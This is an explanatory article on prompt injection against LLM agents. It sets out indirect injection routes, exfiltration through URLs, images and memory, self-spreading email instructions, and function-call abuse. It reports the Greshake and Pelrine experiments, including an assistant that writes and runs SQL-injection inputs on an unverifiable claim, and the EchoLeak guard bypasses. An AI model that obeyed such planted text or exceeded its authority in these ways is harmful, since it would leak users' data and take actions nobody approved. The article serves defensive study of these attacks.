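# Layered guards against prompt injection in LLM agents: data leaks and unauthorised API calls

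## What is prompt injection, and how can it make an agent break a security policy?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. The attacker writes text that reaches the model together with the developer's instructions and changes what the software does. In a translation service, the result may only be a wrong translation. The attack can do more harm when the software is an LLM agent, a language model that repeatedly calls tools to carry out a task. An agent may be able to search private files, send messages and spend money, and an attacker who can steer it can use those abilities.

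On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was told to translate a sentence but instead followed an instruction inside it. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security hole and named it prompt injection, after SQL injection. In that much older attack, someone types fragments of a database command into an input field, such as a website's username box, and the database runs them.

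### How an agent works

Take an office assistant with four tools: it can read an employee's mail, search the company's files, send mail and pay invoices. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle that follows, using OpenAI's coding agent as the example. Applied to the office assistant, it runs like this:

1. An ordinary program around the model assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and its limits, then a description of each tool, then the employee's request.
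2. The program converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. The model produces more tokens, and the program turns these back into text.
3. That text is either an answer for the employee or a tool call, a structured request that a program run a function or an outside API (an interface through which one program uses another) with given arguments. Here it is a request for today's mail.
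4. The program runs the call and appends the result, the full text of the messages, to the prompt.
5. The program sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program acts on that text, for example by opening a mailbox or moving money. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, and in Codex each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A message fetched at the start of a task therefore stays in the input for every later step, unless the program condenses a long conversation to save space.

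### Why the model cannot simply ignore planted instructions

Developers label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's interface, each item has one of these roles, in order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Agents add a role for tool results, which the model should use as information and never follow as instructions. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the prompt, so whether a model acts on them correctly depends on what it learned in training.

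In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models keep track of role labels. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. When a text's label and style disagreed, the probes mostly detected the role that the text resembled. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but the researchers measured the confusion before the model had generated any of its response.

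SQL injection has a clean fix, the parameterised query, which sets the structure of the database command before inserting the user's text, so the database cannot interpret that text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his original post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current language models. David C explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database treats commands and stored data differently by design, but a language model has no such distinction to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

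In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes prompt injection and SQL injection as similar because data and instructions share a channel in both. David C calls the comparison dangerous because developers who overlook the differences can end up with badly weakened defences. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. Training can make a model much less likely to follow planted instructions, but this is weaker protection than a parameterised query gives a database.

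### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

People often use these terms loosely. The table separates them by the attacker's position and the likely victim.

| Attack | Who supplies the text | What the text overrides | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user, typing into the application | The application developer's instructions | The developer or the company that runs the application |
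| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, through mail, web pages or files that the agent reads | The user's task, and often the developer's instructions as well | The user, or the user's employer |
| Jailbreaking | Normally the user | The restrictions on what the model will produce | The model's provider, or people whom the output helps to hurt |

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without access to the victim's system puts text where the agent will find it. To attack the office assistant, they only need an email address to send the text to.

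The categories overlap. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack, and notes that an indirect injection can also contain a jailbreak. Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by whether an application joins trusted and untrusted text into one prompt. The distinction matters to anyone buying a guard, because a detector trained on jailbreaks learns to spot requests for forbidden content. It may well miss a request to forward some sales figures, which contains nothing forbidden and is an attack only because it came from an untrusted source.

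### Two ways to break a security policy

A security policy is the set of rules on who may see which data and which actions the agent may take for whom. Suppose that under the office assistant's policy, personnel and finance files must stay inside the company, and the assistant may pay an invoice only if the employee has approved it.

An attack can break the first rule by leaking data. A stranger sends the employee a message with planted instructions. Without having opened it, the employee asks the assistant for the morning's summary. The assistant fetches the mail, and its next two tool calls search the company's files for salary records and send them to an outside address. It then writes the summary, which may look normal, so an employee who reads nothing else has no reason to suspect a leak.

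An unauthorised action breaks the second rule. This time the message looks like it came from a supplier, and the assistant pays an invoice that the employee never approved. No confidential file has left the company, so a guard that checks only for data leaks would miss the attack.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses such cases in terms of a source (a way for the attacker to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In both stories, the inbox is the source, and the sinks are the tool that sends mail and the tool that pays invoices. Removing either the source or the sink would end the danger, but it would also make the office assistant much less useful.

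Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, draw the trust boundary that researchers now commonly use. The system prompt and what the user types are trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, file contents, tool results, the agent's saved memory and the output of other agents. One weakness of this boundary is that the user may paste in a stranger's text without checking it.

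### The confused deputy

The assistant had permission to search the files, send mail and pay invoices, and every tool call it made was valid under the rules of the system that carried it out. The attacker did not steal a password or break into a server in either story.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this situation its name in computer security. It describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the debugging output replaced the billing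 data.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the operators who had installed it, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. The remedy was a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would supply a capability for the debugging file, the operators would supply one for the statistics file, and the compiler would use each for its intended purpose.

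An agent is harder to repair in this way. The compiler's programmer knew which lines of code wrote debugging output and which wrote statistics. The office assistant's model processes the developer's prompt, the employee's request and the stranger's message together, and when it issues a call to send mail, nothing in the call records which of the three led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises designers to treat a successful injection as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Narisetty and colleagues similarly describe injection in an agent as a problem of authorisation rather than content.

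### Guards, thresholds and error rates

A guard is a component outside the agent's decision-making that inspects text or actions and can block them. In the office assistant example, an input guard would check the stranger's message before the assistant acted on it. An action guard would check the proposed payment before the program ran it. An output guard would check anything about to leave the system, such as the email with the salary records.

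Many guards are classifiers, which label each item as an attack or as harmless. A typical classifier gives each item a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the guard blocks items that score above a threshold the operator picks. The guard's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate.

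Because attacks are rare, even a guard with a low false-alarm rate can block far more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose an office receives 10,000 messages a month, ten of which carry injections, and its guard has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The guard stops nine of the ten attacks but also blocks about 100 innocent messages. Roughly eleven out of every twelve blocked messages are therefore harmless, and staff will be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking. The tenth attack still reaches the assistant, and the attacker may need only that one to obtain a fraudulent payment.

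Developers sometimes summarise a classifier by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. AUC does not account for the threshold, and it holds only for the texts in the test. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector that reached an AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another test set.

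With errors on that scale, developers rarely want to depend on one guard. Defence in depth means using several, so that an attack succeeds only if it passes all of them. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described overlapping safeguards for the company's browser agent but conceded that prompt injection was still unsolved. Willison worried that the phrase "defence in depth" creates false confidence, because a determined attacker will eventually manage an attack that is harder but still possible. His objection is a fair reason not to call the problem solved, but a weaker reason not to add a second guard, which may still stop many attacks that the first one misses.

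How many attacks get past a set of guards depends on whether the guards make the same mistakes. Two guards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated. NIST cautions that detectors built on language models may tend to fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. If so, a message that steers the assistant is also more likely than average to get past its guard.

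## What did Greshake et al. show about leaking data?

Before 2023, research on prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues asked what would change once companies connected language models to search engines, mailboxes and other programs, and their paper was the first systematic account of indirect injection. They started from an accidental example involving Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. Someone had written a critical post about the chatbot, and when asked to look that person up, it read the post and turned hostile towards them. The researchers wanted to know what an attacker could do by planting text on purpose.

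Greshake et al. first posted their paper in February 2023 and substantially extended it that May. After they presented it at the Black Hat security conference that summer, Willison (2023) wrote that he had not yet seen a more thorough review of such attacks.

Greshake et al. classify attacks by how the planted text reaches the model and by the harm that follows. An attacker can leave text on a web page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it into a chat. The table lists the six kinds of harm, with the demonstrations for each.

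| Threat | What the researchers demonstrated | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxes out the user's name and puts it in a link | Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot offers a fake gift card to obtain a shopping-account login | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The chatbot recommends a harmful link; an email assistant forwards the planted message | Bing Chat; mock assistant |
| Intrusion | The assistant fetches new orders from a server or picks up old ones from its memory; a code assistant makes altered suggestions | Mock assistant; GitHub Copilot |
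| Manipulated content | The chatbot gives false summaries, hides a news source or slips in advertising | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The chatbot times out or runs useless searches | Bing Chat |

Information gathering, self-forwarding email and intrusion are the threats most directly relevant to whether an agent follows a security policy, though fraud, false summaries and time-outs can also do real damage.

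### The three test beds

The researchers built synthetic assistants for attacks that needed tools Bing Chat lacked. An early version used text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and LangChain, an open-source library for connecting models to tools. A later version used GPT-4. Depending on the test, the assistant could search the web, view the page in the user's browser, fetch a web address, handle email, look up contacts or store notes.

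These tools were simulated. When the model called one, the researchers supplied content they had prepared, such as an email with planted instructions. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0. At that setting, repeated runs give nearly the same output.

Bing Chat was a real product that ran in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and could read the open page if the user allowed it. Kai Greshake said in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* that the team gained access to it only after posting the first version of the paper. For the paper's tests, the researchers opened local files in the browser and did not plant anything where other people's chatbots might retrieve it.

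They also tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. To make relevant suggestions, Copilot added snippets from other files to the model's input, so an attacker could use those files to inject prompts.

### Drawing out a user's name

In the information-gathering demonstration, the planted text gave Bing Chat the hidden goal of learning the user's real name without arousing suspicion. The chatbot carried on a friendly conversation, asked for the name and then suggested a link whose address contained it. Clicking the link would pass the name to whoever ran the site.

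Greshake explained on the project's website that the user only had to talk to Bing Chat while the page with the planted text was open. They did not have to ask about the page, and a person looking at it would not see the text. Greshake also told Vice that the injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. The attacker did not need to control the site, because a comment posted on it could carry the text. In another example, the chatbot said it was placing an order for the user and needed their credit card details.

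The researchers had already tried to extract a name with text-davinci-003 by having the assistant send it out in a search query. The model often failed to ask for the name, or obtained it and did not pass it on. The attack worked only after the researchers got the planted command into the assistant's own replies, where it stayed in the conversation. Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, carried out the attack much more fluently. The two set-ups differed too much for a controlled comparison, but the result fits the researchers' expectation that models better at following instructions will also be better at following planted ones.

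These tests show less than a theft of stored files would, because the user typed the name during the conversation and the link worked only if the user clicked it. The researchers did not measure how many real people would do either, and acknowledged that the chatbot's attempts at persuasion could be blatant. In the office assistant example, by contrast, the agent finds the salary records and sends them out without the employee's help.

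Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. Greshake noted on his website that Bing Chat could no longer read pages hosted on GitHub Pages, a free service for publishing websites. Blocking that host may have stopped a particular demonstration, but an attacker could still put the same text on any other site Bing Chat could read.

### How reading can send data out

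A security policy might allow an agent to read web pages but forbid it to send messages. The paper explains why this may not prevent a leak. Fetching a page is meant only to obtain information, but the program has to send the server the page's address, which can contain other text. Whoever runs the server can record that address.

Without its tool for sending mail, the office assistant could still leak data if it can search the company's files and fetch web pages. Planted instructions could make it look up a salary and request a page from the attacker's server, with the figure in the address. The attacker would receive the salary with the request, even if the server returned an empty page. A search query can leak data in a similar way if it causes a request to reach the attacker.

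A tool that fetches web pages is therefore both a source and a sink, because it can bring in the attacker's instructions and send out the victim's data. An action guard that checks only tools with names such as "send" or "upload" would miss this leak, and so would an output guard that inspects only outgoing mail. The risk depends on whether a request reaches a server outside the company and what information it contains, so reading a file on the company's own server does not create the same risk.

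In the Bing Chat demonstration, the user still had to click the link for the data to leak. A security researcher described a way around this in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a blog post from later in 2023. Bing Chat could include images in its answers, and the browser loaded them automatically, so an image address containing private data would send that data out as soon as the answer appeared.

### Forwarding, remote control and memory

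The email demonstration used the GPT-4 assistant with a prepared inbox and address book. The user asked it to check for new mail. One message contained instructions to send the same message to every contact, so the assistant looked up the three contacts and wrote an email to each. Greshake and colleagues compared the planted text to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. If each recipient also had an assistant that read incoming mail, the message could keep spreading without anyone deciding to forward it.

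Under a policy that lets the assistant send only what its user has approved, each of those emails would be an unauthorised action. The assistant told the user that it had followed the instructions in the message and written to all the contacts, but only after sending the emails.

In another demonstration, an injection had already compromised the assistant, with instructions to check a web address for updates before handling each new request. When the user asked for a summary of a page about birds, the assistant first fetched the attacker's latest instructions, then read the page and summarised it in a pirate accent, as instructed. An attacker with such a channel can change the agent's instructions after the original injection, and the agent can send information back through the addresses it requests. The researchers had found it difficult to make text-davinci-003 keep doing this over several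 exchanges.

They also gave the assistant a simple note store to imitate long-term memory. During a compromised session, the assistant saved part of the attacker's instructions there. The researchers then started a fresh copy of the assistant with an empty conversation. It behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the previous conversation, when it read the note and began following the attacker's instructions again. Clearing a conversation therefore does not remove an injection that has reached the memory, and a guard that checks incoming mail and web pages but not the agent's own notes would miss the injection when the agent reads it back.

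The pirate accent in the last two tests was a harmless stand-in for a malicious action. It showed that the attacker's instructions had reached the model and changed its behaviour, but not that the model would have obeyed an order to steal files, which its training might have made it more likely to refuse.

Greshake et al. also showed that an attacker can start an attack with a short piece of planted text. They hid an instruction in a copy of Wikipedia's article on Albert Einstein. The instruction made the assistant run another search, which returned a longer set of instructions. In the version for text-davinci-003, the hidden instruction took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the model's input, or 1.8%, so an injection can work even when most of the input is ordinary text. An input guard would have to inspect the result of every search, because the first page may contain only a small part of the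 attack.

### Three general observations

Bing Chat appeared to filter what users typed and what it answered, but text that it blocked in the chat box got through when it arrived on a web page. Greshake and colleagues could only infer this from the chatbot's behaviour, since Microsoft had not disclosed its defences. If they were right, the filter was placed to stop direct injection and jailbreaks, and the attack came in through content that it did not check.

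The attacks also took little skill. Many of the planted texts worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling and grammar mistakes in place to show this. Earlier attacks on machine-learning systems had often required specialised mathematics or access to the model's training, whereas these required only plain instructions placed where the model would read them.

The third observation was that an injection could influence the model's later tool calls, and that the results of those calls could then reinforce the injection. In one test, planted text told Bing Chat to persuade users that the *New York Times* was untrustworthy. The chatbot ran searches and cited a report that Twitter had removed the newspaper's verification badge, which had little to do with the newspaper's accuracy. The researchers warned that this could be more dangerous in more autonomous systems. An agent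 that makes hundreds of calls has many more opportunities to build on a planted instruction than a chatbot that runs a few searches.

Greshake et al. identified a difficulty in building a guard, though they did not test one of their own. A filter could look for instructions in retrieved text and remove them. If the filter is a capable language model trained to follow instructions, the attacker's text may steer it too. A simpler model is less exposed but may miss a disguised attack. Disguised attacks were a practical concern, because an encoded injection had worked on Bing Chat.

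### Limits of the evidence

The results are qualitative. The paper reproduces conversations in which the attacks worked but doesn't report how often they succeed. Greshake and colleagues explained that a proper measurement would have to cover many versions of the planted text, many user requests and long conversations, and left this for future work. Running the mock assistants at temperature 0 makes a demonstration easier to repeat, but one repeatable success is little evidence of how well the same attack would work if the user's question changed slightly.

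Greshake and colleagues tested the email and memory attacks, which come closest to what a workplace agent could do, only on mock systems. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, or to ChatGPT's plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside services. They also could not reproduce the undisclosed defences of commercial products. Later in 2023, Pelrine and colleagues tested unauthorised function calls through one of OpenAI's interfaces.

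The GPT-4 mock-up probably made the attacks easier by passing emails, web pages and stored notes to the model as system messages, the label with the highest priority. This gave planted text the same authority as the developer's instructions, whereas a well-designed agent would label such content as tool results. The assistant's system prompt included a one-line warning to avoid prompt injections, but the assistant followed the planted instructions anyway. Such a warning was therefore not a dependable defence, at least when the attacker's text carried the same label as the warning.

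The Copilot result was the most fragile. The researchers put instructions in a comment inside a software package, and Copilot's suggestions changed when that file was open beside the programmer's own. The effect was much weaker when they embedded the text in larger applications. GitHub did not publish how Copilot selected its snippets, so the researchers could not say how often the attack would work in practice. A programmer would also have to accept the altered suggestion before it could do harm.

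Nobody can now repeat the tests on exactly the same systems. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024 and the original release of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot in November 2023 and has since changed its underlying model and interface. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) describes how GitHub Copilot's code completion moved beyond its original Codex model in July 2023. It moved to a model based on GPT-4.1 two years later, according to GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025). The demonstrations are therefore poor evidence of how easily the same attacks would succeed against a current product. But the routes they exposed, through retrieved text, stored notes and requested addresses, do not depend on a particular model and exist wherever a developer gives an agent the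 same tools.

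## What did Pelrine et al. show about unauthorised function calls?

Greshake and colleagues had to simulate their email assistant's tools, but by the end of 2023 developers could build a similar assistant on a commercial service, OpenAI's Assistants API. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues attacked that service to find its weaknesses. Their attacks on it mostly tested whether someone could make an assistant call a function they had no right to use, rather than whether it would leak data.

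On this service, an assistant consisted of stored settings: a model (GPT-4 in these tests), the developer's instructions and a list of functions. Developers could also give it files to use in its answers. OpenAI uses "function call" to mean a tool call that follows a schema, which is a formal description of the function's name, purpose and arguments.

### A customer attacks a food-delivery service

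The researchers invented a food-delivery business whose assistant took orders and helped customers. The assistant could call several functions, including one to fetch the menu and one to order a dish. In a companion post, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), they explained that a developer might leave such functions unprotected because customers can reach them only through the assistant, so the developer assumes nobody will send strange inputs. Yet some of the functions could trigger privileged actions if given the right inputs.

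The attacker in these tests was an ordinary customer typing into the chat. When the customer asked which functions the assistant could call, it listed them all, with their full schemas. The assistant could probably read these directly, since function definitions go into the system message, according to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*. Disclosure does no damage by itself, but it helps an attacker work out which programs and databases are behind the chat window.

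The assistant would also call any of these functions with whatever arguments the customer specified, even if their types did not match the schema, such as when the schema required a number and the customer gave something else. The post's fictional attacker uses this to place fake orders.

The third finding was that the assistant helped to attack its own back end. A user who claimed to be a security tester asked it to try SQL injection, the database attack described earlier, on the ordering function. The assistant warned that this could damage a real database but wrote ten malicious inputs anyway. It then declined to run them outside a test environment. The user replied that this was a test environment, and the assistant ran them, although it had no way to check the claim.

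The functions were stand-ins that returned "success" whatever they received, so no database was breached. The experiment measured what the assistant would send, not what a real server would have done with it. A server that used parameterised queries would have treated the ten inputs as plain text for dish names. But the attacker needed no knowledge of databases, because the assistant wrote and sent the inputs.

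OpenAI has since dealt with part of the second finding. Its strict mode makes arguments fit the schema, and the newer Responses API tries to apply it by default. Strict mode ensures that an order number is a number, but a call that fits the schema can still refund an order that belongs to another customer.

### An uploaded file attacks the user

In the next set of tests, the attack came from a document rather than the user, which makes it an indirect injection. Pelrine and colleagues gave an assistant the Wikipedia article on Hillary Clinton with an added instruction to present its contents negatively and not to mention the instruction. When asked for a summary, the assistant called Clinton a polarising figure and described her time in office as marred by controversy, although the article was neutral. A planted instruction could also make the assistant do something else instead of summarising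 the document.

The researchers then changed the instruction to request a function call. They deliberately chose a function that looked dangerous, which could transfer any amount of money to any bank account. The assistant called the function, although the user had asked only for a summary.

These injections worked only when the assistant retrieved the passage that contained them. A retrieval system usually divides a long file into passages and adds only those that best match the user's question to the prompt, so the rest of the file never reaches the model. Suppose the office assistant has a 60-page contract with an instruction planted on page 50. An employee who asks about the delivery dates on page 3 gets a normal answer. The attack starts a week later, when someone asks about the penalty clause beside the planted text.

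The attacker therefore has less control than with an email that the assistant reads in full. But the victim can't conclude from a few normal answers that a file is safe. An input guard could scan the whole file once, when it arrives, but would have to find a short instruction in a lot of ordinary text. It could instead check the retrieved passages, which are exactly the text the model is about to receive, but it would have to run again for every question.

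A warning in the assistant's general instructions stopped it from obeying the file and transferring money, but the attack still worked when the researchers put the same warning in the description of the transfer function. OpenAI's guide places function descriptions in the system message, along with the general instructions. If the Assistants API did the same, both warnings had the highest-priority label, so priority doesn't explain the difference. The model may have treated the function's description as reference material and the general instructions as orders, though the experiment didn't test this.

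The warning in Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant had failed, perhaps because the planted text also carried the system label. Two small tests with conflicting results don't justify relying on a warning, but adding one takes almost no effort.

### The fine-tuning experiments and a failed jailbreak

The paper's most widely quoted numbers come from a different kind of attack, which uses fine-tuning: further training of a finished model on a developer's own examples. OpenAI had begun to offer fine-tuning for GPT-4, and Pelrine and colleagues found that 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones could be enough to remove core safeguards. The attacker has to train the model, which can't be done by sending an email or uploading a contract.

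In one of these experiments, the model leaked private data. Pelrine et al. fine-tuned GPT-4 on ten questions and answers about people's email addresses, then asked it for the addresses of 20 AI researchers who were not in the examples. The model gave the right address for at least 10 of the 20, including some that would have been hard to guess from the name. They counted an address as correct if the model gave it in at least one of five tries, so an attacker might still have to work out which of several answers was right.

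The leaked email addresses had presumably been in GPT-4's original training data, and the fine-tuning got the model to repeat them. Because the leak involved no injected text and no tool call, neither an input guard nor an action guard would have caught it. An output guard that looks for email addresses could have, but in this scenario the attacker is also the developer and would be unlikely to install one.

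The paper also reports a failed attempt to jailbreak GPT-4 through function outputs. The researchers had functions return text meant to make the model produce content it would normally refuse. This could plausibly have worked, because a model trained mainly to refuse harmful requests from users might be less likely to refuse those that come from a function. The failure is only weak evidence that GPT-4 resists injection in general, since a model can resist jailbreaks through a channel and still follow other instructions from it. The text in the uploaded file had made the assistant transfer money without asking it for any forbidden content.

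### How often do such attacks succeed?

Pelrine and colleagues tested one company's assistants, built on one model, in a handful of case studies. They did not report how often the function-call attacks succeeded or how the results changed with the wording of a request. Their work shows that these failures could happen on a commercial service and that finding them did not take much effort.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing rates for attacks by the user. In its test, an assistant with 33 tools runs a simulated shop under a written policy that explicitly forbids whatever the attacker wants, such as sending a new gift card to an outside email address without prior approval. A language model plays the attacker, a customer who can't see the policy or the tools. It tells a plausible story, adapts to the assistant's replies and keeps negotiating after a refusal.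 When it runs out of tactics, it asks for something the policy allows, if such an option exists.

An assistant fails if it calls a forbidden tool or leaves the shop's records in an incorrect state. The table gives the share of conversations in which the assistant failed.

| Assistant | Attacker improvises | Attacker follows a planned story and tactics | Same kind of attack after an unrelated, legitimate request |
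|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

Some of these failures were refusals rather than unauthorised actions. An assistant also failed if it resisted the attack but then refused the permitted request, perhaps because it still distrusted the customer. The attacks came from 17 basic scenarios in one kind of business, so the exact percentages wouldn't apply to a bank or a hospital. Still, all these models are far newer than GPT-4, and each had the relevant rule in its instructions.

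OpenAI's own tests give a much more favourable picture. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has retired an older injection test, "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score too well for it to be useful. In newer tests, where an automated attacker generates the injections, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks and about 0.05% of direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These figures are shares of test attempts, not the chance of a breach in a real product.

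GPT-5.6 Sol failed about once in 2,000 direct attacks in OpenAI's test and in more than a third of conversations in the simulated shop. Part of the gap comes from the shop's broad definition of failure, and part from the kind of attack. OpenAI's direct attacks try to override higher-priority instructions, and the company trains its models against automated attackers of the same kind. The simulated customer argues that its case falls within the rules or that another employee has already approved it, so it never has to override anything openly, and the assistant has to judge whether the claim is true. A model can be very good at recognising attempts to replace its instructions and still be easily persuaded to misapply them.

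### Treating every function as public

Pelrine and colleagues advised developers to treat any function that an assistant can call like a publicly exposed API. A company that opens an API to the internet expects strangers to send it anything, so its code checks who is calling, whether they are allowed to do what they ask, and whether the input is safe to process. The food-delivery developer skipped these checks because the assistant stood between the customers and the functions, but in the tests the assistant passed on whatever a customer wanted to send.

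The ordering function should take the customer's identity from the login, never from the model. OpenAI now similarly advises in its guide that if the program already knows an order number, the refund function should have no argument for it and ordinary code should fill it in. OpenAI suggests this to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security because an attacker can't persuade a model to change a value that the model doesn't set.

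Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried a version of the advice in their simulated shop by adding fixed checks, written from the shop's policy, that inspected each proposed change before it ran. The average failure rate across the six assistants fell from 39% to 31%. The checks could use the arguments, the database and the results of earlier tool calls, but not the conversation, so they could miss a violation that showed only in what the customer had said.

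The advice still applies, although OpenAI has shut down the Assistants API, the service that prompted it. The company gave developers a year's notice in *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025) and closed the service on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*, which directs them to the Responses API. OpenAI has also announced that it is closing its fine-tuning service to ordinary customers, who can start no new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Nobody can rerun the original experiments, but under the Responses API the developer's program still receives a function name and arguments from a model and still has to decide whether to act on them.

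The checks used on public APIs protect a company from its customers, but they do much less to protect a customer whose assistant has read a planted instruction. If the money-transfer function had checked that the user was logged in and owned the account, the call would still have passed, even though the user had never asked for the transfer, because the user was entitled to make it. To stop it, the program would have to show the user the amount and recipient before paying, or apply a rule that a request for a summary can never lead to a payment.

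## Have such attacks worked against deployed products?

Such attacks have worked against deployed products several times. During 2025, researchers planted text that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and an assistant connected to GitHub leak private data, and made Google's Gemini assistant do things its user had not asked for. In February 2026, an attacker released an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline, probably after injecting instructions into an agent that Cline's developers ran. Greshake and Pelrine mostly attacked assistants they had set up themselves, so these cases are better evidence of how well attacks work against the guards in real products.

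### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email an employee who does. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim made Copilot leak data with a single email.

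The email had no effect until the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. The need for retrieval had limited the attacker in Pelrine and colleagues' tests, but Copilot retrieved Aim's email for questions on various topics. Following the email's instructions, Copilot took the most sensitive information from its prompt, put it in the address of an image and included the image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker, much as in the Bing Chat leak of 2023.

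Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. They had to use Copilot, but the only unusual thing they would have seen was, at most, a broken image. The attack got past all three guards Microsoft had in place.

| Guard | What it was for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Input guard: a classifier that checked incoming text | Keeping injections away from the model | The email read like ordinary instructions to its human recipient |
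| Output guard: a filter on Copilot's answers | Removing links and images that pointed outside the company | The filter recognised only some of the ways to write them |
| A list of approved addresses in the browser | Stopping images from loading from unknown sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request |

The classifier is harder to repair than the filter or the list of addresses, which a programmer can fix once someone has found the gap. Ravia argued that such an email is inherently difficult to detect, because its instructions could easily be meant for a person, and that developers have few good examples of real injections to train the classifier on.

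The extra guards slowed the researchers down, but they could also work on each one separately. An early version of the attack got past the classifier and the filter but leaked data only if the employee clicked a link. The researchers then switched to an image, found that the browser blocked it, and searched the approved addresses until one worked.

Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft began to strip certain links and images from external content. It also reportedly let customers stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, which is safer but makes the assistant less useful to anyone who deals with clients or suppliers.

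The flaw is listed in the CVE catalogue, a public record of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), but CISA made that entry only three days after the announcement.

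### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent browses the web and writes reports, and users can connect it to their Gmail account. In an attack named ShadowLeak, an email contained instructions, hidden from the user, for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. Greshake and colleagues had warned of this way of leaking data in 2023.

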